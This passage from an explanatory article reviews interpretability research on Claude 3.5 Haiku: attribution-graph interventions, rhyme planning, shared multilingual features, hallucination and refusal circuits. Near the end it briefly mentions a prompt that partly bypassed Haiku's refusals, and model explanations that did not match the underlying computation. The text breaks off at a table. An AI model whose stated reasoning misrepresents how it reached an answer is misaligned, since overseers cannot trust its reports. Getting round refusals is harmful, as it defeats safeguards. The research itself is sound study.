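The model still names state capitals when "Dallas" is suppressed, but not the right one. When "capital" is suppressed, it names the right state instead of its capital. Damage to a single memorised link from Dallas to Austin would be unlikely to produce these two different kinds of mistake.

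Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the intermediate step. They computed a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with places taken from four other prompts.

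| Features put in place of Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

The intervention had to be four times as strong for the places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt, which is about a state.

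### Which results could have turned out otherwise

Some of these results were close to certain in advance. Suppose the patch covers every layer in which a source feature writes before its target reads. With attention fixed, the target's pre-activation changes by

$$(M-1)\,a_{s\to t},$$

apart from small effects of normalisation. This is the edge weight from the graph times a number the researchers chose. An edge of 0.8 and a factor of −1 lower the pre-activation by 1.6, whatever Claude's own MLPs would have done. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct effects come "for free".

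Only effects beyond the intervention layer can contradict the graph. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, then inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C and the token change as predicted depends on the original model. They may not if mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect, or if the path from B to C exists only in the stand-in. In the Dallas experiment, the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence for the graph, while the change from Austin to other capitals is much stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also regard changes in the model's output as the most important check, here and in their other case studies.

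A graph also predicts which features an intervention should barely affect. The research model 18L gives "basketball" a 65 per cent probability as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Its graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports, and another from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but affected the other supernode less, as expected of parallel paths.

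These experiments hold attention fixed, so they can't show what would happen if changing the model's activity also altered where it attends. They test the graph under the same assumption used to build it, but Claude might respond differently when its attention can change.

### Strong pushes and well-chosen layers

Switching features off is often not enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set them to negative multiples of their original activity. A factor of −2, for example, takes features from +1 to −2, which removes three times what they were contributing. When the researchers injected features from another prompt, they often used activations well above the usual levels.

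The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. A patch that ends at the intervention layer leaves out whatever the feature writes later, and the transcoder's reconstruction errors may contain some of the same information. The number of features in a supernode also matters. In the acronym example, "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. Inhibiting "say _A" at −1 barely changed the logit for "DAG", and an effect appeared only at −5.

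These are reasonable explanations, but large pushes take the model away from the state the graph describes, and almost any model will give a different answer if disturbed enough. The Dallas results are convincing because they are specific. A disturbance that merely broke the model would not make it answer "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability. Inhibition that only lowers the original answer's probability is much weaker evidence. Because the pushes are large, the table of inhibitions also can't show how much the shortcut contributes. Austin fell to 6 per cent when the "Texas" features were inhibited, but at −2 those features were lowering Austin's probability and could have cancelled out the shortcut's contribution too.

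The choice of intervention layer also affects the result. In 18L, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. A patch that ends before layer 13 lets those features respond. A patch that ends later holds fixed more of the MLPs that would pass on the effect, so the effect should shrink. A patch over all layers would test nothing, because no MLP could respond. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end layers and use the one with the largest effect. This helps when the best layer isn't known, but it also selects the result most favourable to the graph. Choosing the layer before seeing the results would make the test stricter.

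### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Case studies can't show how often such experiments would succeed on features that nobody picked out, so Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in each later feature. They compared each change with the switched-off feature's influence on the later one in the graph, counted over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

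This is a good result, with two qualifications. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared only the sizes of effects. A feature that promoted its target would have counted as a success even if the graph showed it suppressing that target. The researchers also applied each change in the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement for nearby targets comes from direct effects that the method almost guarantees.

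A harder test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both models at one token position and recorded how each model's internal state moved, layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two figures fit together, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of

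$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

times their squared length. The movements are clearly related, but they point about 37 degrees apart after a single layer.

Errors compound over later layers. The predicted and actual changes gradually diverge in direction, and their sizes can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. PLTs did about as well on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it built up slightly faster over several layers. The largest transcoders were also slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

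The case studies can succeed even though the general agreement decays quickly, because they test much less. The researchers usually change several features together and check whether other groups and the output go up or down, whereas a graph makes a numerical prediction for every feature at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation very coarse and conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at that level. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that researchers call a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's. That criticism doesn't fit these measurements, which compare internal responses to a change, but they still give little reason to trust a long chain of steps without testing it.

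### When the stand-in learns another mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not reward a CLT for using the same mechanism as the original model. They say the CLT may fail to do so on the Copenhagen prompt, because its graph leaves out interactions between Copenhagen and Denmark features that may occur in 18L.

The problem doesn't require a cross-layer design. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated it with a transcoder for a single layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer does this with two neurons per number:

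$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer. The original layer has no such feature, but adding it lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

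Olah also tried a remedy using the Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes with each input. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorising feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the transcoder when its Jacobian differed from the layer's removed the memorising feature, though it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, since superposition probably blurs it.

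*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows a failure that bears more directly on multi-step reasoning. The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew its mechanism exactly. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons:

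$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, it used no features in the second layer at all. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. It is easy to see that such a shortcut exists. The expression

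$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 for the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15, and three more expressions of this form, with some signs reversed, cover the remaining positive cases. A graph from this CLT would show several one-step paths in place of the real two-step one. PLTs trained on the same network recovered both steps.

The shortcut agrees with the network on every training input but not on every possible input. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the network gives $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$, while all four shortcut expressions give 0.

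An ordinary intervention could miss the mistake. For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), a researcher could suppress the CLT feature that recognises them, with the patch ending at the first layer. This removes $e$ and $g$ from the real network, whose second layer then computes $i=0$. The answer disappears, as the faulty graph predicts, although the effect passed through a step that the graph doesn't contain. To expose the error, the researcher would have to block $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ on their way to the second layer and change nothing else. The real answer would then disappear, while the graph predicts no change. But only someone who already suspected a missing step would think to try this.

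The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas PLTs trained in the same way had a fairly even number across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2b, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers. Some of this is by design, since a CLT replaces repeated copies of a feature with a single early one. The researchers also compared graphs for a sentence from the MIT software licence, which the model continues with "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and the researchers found no counterpart to these in the CLT graph. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, so they clearly affect the answer. But nobody knows the full mechanism in Gemma,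 so the comparison can't show which graph is closer to it overall.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2

A real model with a known mechanism is a middle ground between toy networks and Claude. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire tested whether a CLT would find this mechanism.

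The team computed a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. For each feature, it then charted how much the feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending across about 100 prompts with different starting years. Hanna and colleagues had made the same kind of chart for neurons.

The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the match was only partial. The strongest input to the answer "18" was a feature that is active in text before the larger of several years. In the chart, it promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Other features worked only for a narrow range of starting years, such as 6 to 14, or only for 11. They looked more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison. One fairly influential feature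 promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even endings after odd starting years, and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", where a contrasting word comes next.

Goodfire concludes that CLTs find interpretable and relevant parts of the mechanism, though these are less clean than the neurons. The narrow features resemble the shortcuts that a sparsity penalty encourages, but the experiment can't show that the features are wrong. The team chose its features from one prompt and reports no interventions. Its charts also add up everything a feature writes to later layers and ignore how features interact, which may explain why some charts disagree with the text examples. The replication therefore supports using CLTs to find candidate features, but doesn't establish whether they recover how those features work together.

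### What this means for the Dallas result

If CLTs tend to skip intermediate steps, the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is less reliable than the "Texas" step in the same graph. A CLT might create the shortcut by merging two steps into one. The tendency gives no reason to doubt the "Texas" step, because it would hide that step rather than create it. No published intervention isolates the shortcut edge, and the claim that Claude also uses a memorised shortcut rests mainly on the graph.

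The swap experiments don't depend on the CLT having the right mechanism, because the researchers put a particular pattern of activity into Claude itself, and Claude answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed "capital" and left "Texas" alone, the model answered "Texas". The Texas features therefore carry the identity of the state, and the model needs the information that the question is about a capital to get from there to Austin. This result is evidence against the possibility that the California features simply contain an instruction to say "Sacramento", which the graph might suggest because it shows "Texas" raising the logit for Austin directly. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state and uses it to find the capital on this prompt. They don't establish how many smaller steps lie in between, or that Claude answers every question of this form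 in the same way.

Work on other models, without CLTs, supports the same conclusion. *MicroLens* (2026) identifies the words that a model's internal state most resembles at each layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. It becomes readable at the last word of the prompt at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" does. A two-step process requires this order, but a word can be readable without the model using it.

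*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that lead from a city to its country and then to the country's capital. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the city's last token with the state from a city in another country, between layers 4 and 12, changed the answer to that other country's capital on 82 to 84 per cent of prompts. By layer 24, replacing the state at the city's last token had no effect, while replacing it at the prompt's last token changed the answer every time. This shows where the information is as it moves through the model, but the replacement carries over everything about the new city, so it can't isolate the country the way swapping only the "Texas" features isolates the U.S. state.

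*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the Claude experiment. The researchers traced the Dallas prompt through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and supported it with steering experiments. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so an error in a trained stand-in for the model can't have produced that path.

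## Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku: planning, languages and diagnosis

In the Dallas example, the "Texas" step appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found hidden steps of this kind in three other studies: a rhyme word chosen before the line is written, a meaning shared between languages, and a disease that the prompt never names. Like all their published cases, these are ones where the tracing worked, so they show what can happen inside Haiku but not how often it does.

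### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model that outputs one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. According to Anthropic, the team set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected the graph to have one path for the rhyme and another for the sense, meeting at "rabbit".

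An important part of the graph sits at the line break after "grab it,", before the second line begins. Features on the token "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Other features promote parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab". The features for the two candidate words are active only at the line break, so they don't just reflect a rabbit theme running through the whole poem.

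To test whether position matters, the researchers intervened at one token at a time. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected a "green" feature from another poem, and measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. "Rabbit" and "habit" were not active at the other tokens, so the informative result is that injecting "green" there had no effect either.

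Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, discusses the objection that experiments of this kind find the position where a change most affects the output, which need not be where the model chooses a word. Attention heads at the end of the line might simply draw more on the line break than on other tokens. The objection would be serious if the effective position were right before the rhyme, as it was in the small open models that Jacopin tested. But in Haiku, six words separate the line break from the rhyme, and features for suitable rhymes are already active at the line break before any intervention. Jacopin also notes that Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for the steering strength, so it is hard to judge how far they pushed the model from its normal state.

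### The words before the rhyme

The "rabbit" features can also affect words before the last one. In a second graph, which the researchers computed for the word "like" in the middle of the line, these features promote others that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and so help to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model worded the line differently and ended it with the other candidate: "His hunger was a powerful habit".

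They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Without an injection, Haiku followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", but both lead naturally to their last word.

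Some of the other lines are clumsier. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the bot "tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the injected feature represents the animal at least as much as the word. It also leaves some doubt about what the researchers counted as a success.

### Whether to call it planning

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for calling this planning. The model has several alternatives active at once, and shifting the balance between them changes what it writes. It also works backwards from the intended ending to the words before it.

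*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* turns these ideas into a definition of planning with two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits into (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activity is not enough. Many future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable, but the model has no need to plan. A model might also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital.

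The evidence for forward planning in the couplet is strong, because interventions at the line break change a word that comes much later. The evidence for backward planning is good but consists mostly of examples. An alternative explanation is priming, in which an active "rabbit" feature makes rabbits and related words more likely throughout the line without the model aiming at any particular ending. Priming would explain mentions of hares and meadows. It doesn't easily explain why the injected word so often comes last, when in Jacopin's small models a word injected at the line break usually came out as the first word of the line. It also doesn't easily explain the phrase "like a", which isn't especially related to rabbits but allows "rabbit" to follow.

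A stricter test would measure whether the earlier words make the planned word more likely. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, do this for open models by removing the first line and the last word of the second line, then letting the model fill in the missing word. If the second line was written to lead up to a rhyme, the model should often produce the same rhyming word without seeing the word it rhymes with. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a measurement for Haiku.

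The word "planning" therefore seems fair if it means choosing an ending in advance and writing towards it. The plan here is a single word, fewer than ten words ahead. The fact that two rhymes are active at once doesn't show that the model compares them in any elaborate way, and the researchers doubt that a fixed set of features, one for each alternative, could represent more complex plans. How a model would represent those is an open question.

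They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the rest, or the CLT may have no features for the words it plans. The graph would lack planning features in either case, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The "rabbit" graph also contains a late feature that is active just before "rabbit" but makes that token less likely, while promoting the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often see late features like this and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common.

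Maar and colleagues object that the case rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic has since repeated part of the study on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, without a CLT. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one language model to describe the target model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. At the line break of the same couplet, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote them to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, then steered Opus using the difference between the states reconstructed from the original and rewritten descriptions. This succeeded about half the time. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house", though some of the completions were odd.

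This makes it less likely that the plan was an artefact of Haiku's CLT. However, the couplet had been public for more than a year by then, so Opus may have seen it in training, in which case it could have recalled the ending without planning it. The evidence from open models is mixed. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, while Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found only one model that relied on rhyme information at the line break.

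### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In the second study, the researchers examined whether Haiku has separate machinery for each language. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, ending with an open quotation mark, and the model continued with "grand".

The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites, which are active in many languages, lead to features for largeness. In parallel, other features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, track the language of the prompt. Together, the two groups lead the model to answer the French prompt with the French word for "large" rather than the English or Chinese one.

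If this is right, the researchers should be able to change the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language separately. They replaced one group of features at a time.

| Part changed | Where the features are | What replaced them | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | last token, middle layers | features for synonyms | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
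| Operand | the word for "small", early layers | features for heat, from the word "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | last token, first few layers | features for another language | the opposite of "small" in that language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is the study's best evidence that the languages share a mechanism, because features taken from an English sentence would not work in a separate French circuit.

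The synonym features had to be six times as active as on their own prompt. In all three languages, the answer switched at about four times their activity on that prompt. Adding one group of features doesn't automatically cancel the other, because the two groups aren't simply opposites. Every synonym feature's encoder vector has a positive dot product with every antonym feature's, and the decoder vectors are at most slightly opposed.

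The circuits overlap less than the simplified diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. Many of the shared features are therefore active in all three languages but have little influence on the answer in at least one of them. Pruning may exaggerate the difference, since a feature just above the cut-off in one graph can fall just below it in another. Still, these counts are stronger evidence for a shared set of features than for an identical circuit.

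### How widely the languages share features

One word pair can't show how general this is, so Lindsey and colleagues also collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on at least one. If 40 features are active on the English version, 50 on the French one and 30 on both, the overlap is

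$$\frac{30}{40 + 50 - 30} = 0.5.$$

They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which shows how many features would coincide anyway.

The overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model deals with particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic reports that the shared proportion in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

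Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more capable models form more general representations. But two models are too few to establish a trend. Each also had its own transcoder, so part of the difference between them could come from how the transcoders divide concepts into features. The translations may matter too, because a literal translation by Claude probably shares more features with its original than a French or Chinese writer's own text on the subject would.

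### English as the default

Researchers disagree about whether multilingual models "think in English". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle layers use multilingual features, but that English has a special status when the model turns those features into words. The features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on additional features, each of which promotes a word in a single language.

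The English quotation-mark features promote the English word "large" indirectly, by suppressing features that would make it less likely and promote its counterparts in other languages. They have little consistent direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. One of the suppressed features promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes them less likely in other languages, above all English. This suggests that the model defaults to English unless something pushes it towards another language. The researchers don't know whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have such a default.

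### The step the graph couldn't show

The antonym graphs contain edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but they omit a crucial part of the explanation, which is why one leads to the other. The same edges would be wrong on a prompt that asked for a synonym. Lindsey and colleagues inferred that the antonym features act by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't show this effect, and the researchers describe the example as a kind of counterexample to their own approach.

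Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How much an attention head attends from one token to another depends on a score computed from the internal states at both. The researchers split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. They found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large", and that features for "opposite" at the attending token helped direct those heads.

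When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in this role, the model stopped saying "grand" and moved towards "petit" and French words of similar meaning, such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features at the token the model was attending to had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the original guess about attention. They also mean that the first graph could not have explained why the model gave an opposite, although its main features were right.

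### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't name

The third study gives Haiku a problem in differential diagnosis, in which doctors use questions and tests to decide between possible causes of a patient's symptoms. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Its second choice was proteinuria, or protein in the urine.

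Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't contain the word, but the graph has several features for the condition, including some that are most active on the word itself. Pregnancy contributes most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs of the disease, which promote the model's two most likely answers. Weaker features represent a rival explanation, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

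When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive and the model asked about decreased appetite instead. That is a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation, so the model apparently switched to the alternative diagnosis.

The experiment doesn't show exactly which features matter, because the researchers grouped together features for the disease's name, its symptoms and general discussion of it. Suppressing the whole group can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of features already tied to particular symptoms.

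The graph shows the leading diagnosis promoting other signs of the same condition. It doesn't show the model choosing the question that best separates the two diagnoses, though both processes would often produce the same question. Lindsey and colleagues list this as something to investigate, ideally with cases where two diagnoses are about equally likely.

After answering, Haiku wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which agrees with the graph. Such agreement can't be taken for granted, because Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the graph for that calculation.

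### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues describe three similar prompts more briefly, from their graphs and without interventions. In the first, a woman develops a severe headache at the gym, and Haiku asks about neck stiffness. The graph contains features for sudden headaches and for bleeding around the brain, a sensible concern, but also for symptoms of meningitis, which is not particularly likely here. In the second, a student has a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, and Haiku asks about a rash. Features for the stiff neck activate features for meningitis, which promote "rash".

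The third case is harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man has been increasingly tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by the evening. Haiku asks about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promote the question but receive only weak input from any of the symptoms in the prompt.

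Chest pain is a good question because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. The model's written explanation also mentions that chest pain could indicate an immediate danger. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether either consideration influenced the choice. The model might have compared the two conditions, given extra weight to the more urgent one, or simply associated heart trouble with chest pain. Each would lead to the same question, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know which process it used.

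## Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku: false answers, refusals, misleading reasoning and a hidden goal

When a language model has no information on a subject, it often makes up a plausible answer, which researchers call hallucination. Pretraining encourages this because it rewards a good guess at the next word even when the model hasn't learned the fact. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about a man they had invented, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat with the assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Fine-tuning had trained the assistant to decline questions it lacks the information to answer, and the researchers wanted to see how it does so.

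### Declining to answer by default

The graph for the first word of the apology has two competing paths. In the weaker one, features related to sport promote the names of sports. In the stronger one, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. In other texts, these features are active where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Here they receive direct input from features that are active in all kinds of dialogue. Declining therefore seems to be the assistant's default, which something has to suppress before Haiku can answer.

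A group of "unknown name" features also promotes "can't answer". It gets its input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, so it too seems to be active unless something suppresses it. The label is partly deduced from the graph, since these features are active on surnames in general.

To find out what suppresses the default, the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were now weaker or inactive. Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features, so the researchers had to compare the two questions to identify the suppressed ones. The "can't answer" features had negative edges from features for Jordan and from "known answer" features, which are active when a user asks about something the assistant probably knows.

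Lindsey and colleagues then changed one group of features at a time on each question.

| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | | start of a refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | known answer | +5× | Chess, 51% |
| Batkin | can't answer | −10× | Chess, 39% |
| Batkin | unknown name | −20× | Chess, 88% |
| Jordan | none | | Basketball, 99.9% |
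| Jordan | known answer | −20× | words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | can't answer | +20× | start of a refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20× | Basketball, 99% |

All but the last of these results fit the graph. Boosting "unknown name" on the Jordan question should have activated "can't answer" and led to a refusal. But "can't answer" stayed at about 8 per cent of its level on the Batkin question, and Haiku still said "Basketball". Stronger boosts broke the model before they produced a refusal. The "known answer" features were still fully active, so they may have cancelled out the boost, but the researchers don't report testing this.

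The successful interventions also required very large changes, which suggests to Lindsey and colleagues that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Earlier work on another model supports this idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that chat fine-tuning put an existing recognition mechanism to a new use. The Haiku study also traces the connections between recognition and refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found that the directions disrupt attention heads that bring facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. Haiku's graphs can't show this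 effect because they hold attention fixed.

At least one model, Qwen3-1.7B, seems to attempt an answer by default rather than decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 factual questions. It answered 402 incorrectly. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei searched 32,768 autoencoder features and found none that marks a coming false answer, but one feature clearly promotes the opening word of a refusal.

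Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku and declined 97.5 per cent of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. The evidence for Llama is only behavioural, but the contrast with Qwen is a good reason not to assume that other models share Haiku's circuit.

### A paper wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy

If recognising a name suppresses the default, a familiar name could do so even when the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about their colleague Joshua Batson, Haiku said it couldn't name one with confidence.

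None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question was active on the Batson question. When the researchers activated them at 5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher with several papers but named none of them. At 15×, it said he had written "The Batson Principle", a nonexistent book about business ethics.

On the Karpathy question, several of the same features were active without any intervention, though less than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. Strongly suppressing these features made both groups more active, and Haiku eventually declined to name a paper without more context. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the false answer came from a misfire: Karpathy's familiar name suppressed the default even though Haiku lacked the information to answer.

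The evidence that the "known answer" features allowed the false answer is fairly good. It is less clear that Haiku didn't know a correct answer, because in one published response it corrects itself and names a 2015 paper that Karpathy did co-write. The suppression test can't distinguish a misfire from correct recognition, because suppressing the same features on the Jordan question also made Haiku uncertain about a fact it knows. The researchers had to know the right answer themselves to call the Karpathy case a misfire.

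### How Haiku recognises harmful requests

Haiku also refuses some requests it could fulfil. For example, it refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed, though it will write one for either product alone. The graph leads from features for the two products to features for the danger of mixing them, and then to general "harmful request" features. These activate refusal features, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

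The researchers checked whether the general features respond to many kinds of harm by using TWERA weights, which estimate connections between features across many prompts rather than in a single graph. The features that activate a general "harmful request" feature include features for particular subjects, such as blackmail and assassination. These specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, while the general features are active mostly in dialogues where a user asks for something harmful.

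The team also computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently influenced Haiku's refusals, and these features were strongly connected to one another. They fall loosely into groups by meaning, so refusal in Haiku looks more complicated than a single yes-or-no switch.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to general features that trigger a refusal. As evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. But a transcoder learns features that are active in its training text, and an assistant's refusals are presumably rare in pretraining data, so these transcoders would have few refusal features regardless of when the model learned them. The connections from features for specific harms to the general refusal features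 are better evidence, and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

The researchers also studied a prompt that partly bypassed Haiku's refusals. The model combined the parts of the request into a harmful whole only after it had begun to answer.

### Written reasoning and the steps behind it

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can use this text to check a model only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems in which Haiku writes an 8 at a crucial step. The brackets in these problems mean rounding down to a whole number.

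| Problem | Answer the user suggested | What Haiku wrote | What the graph shows |
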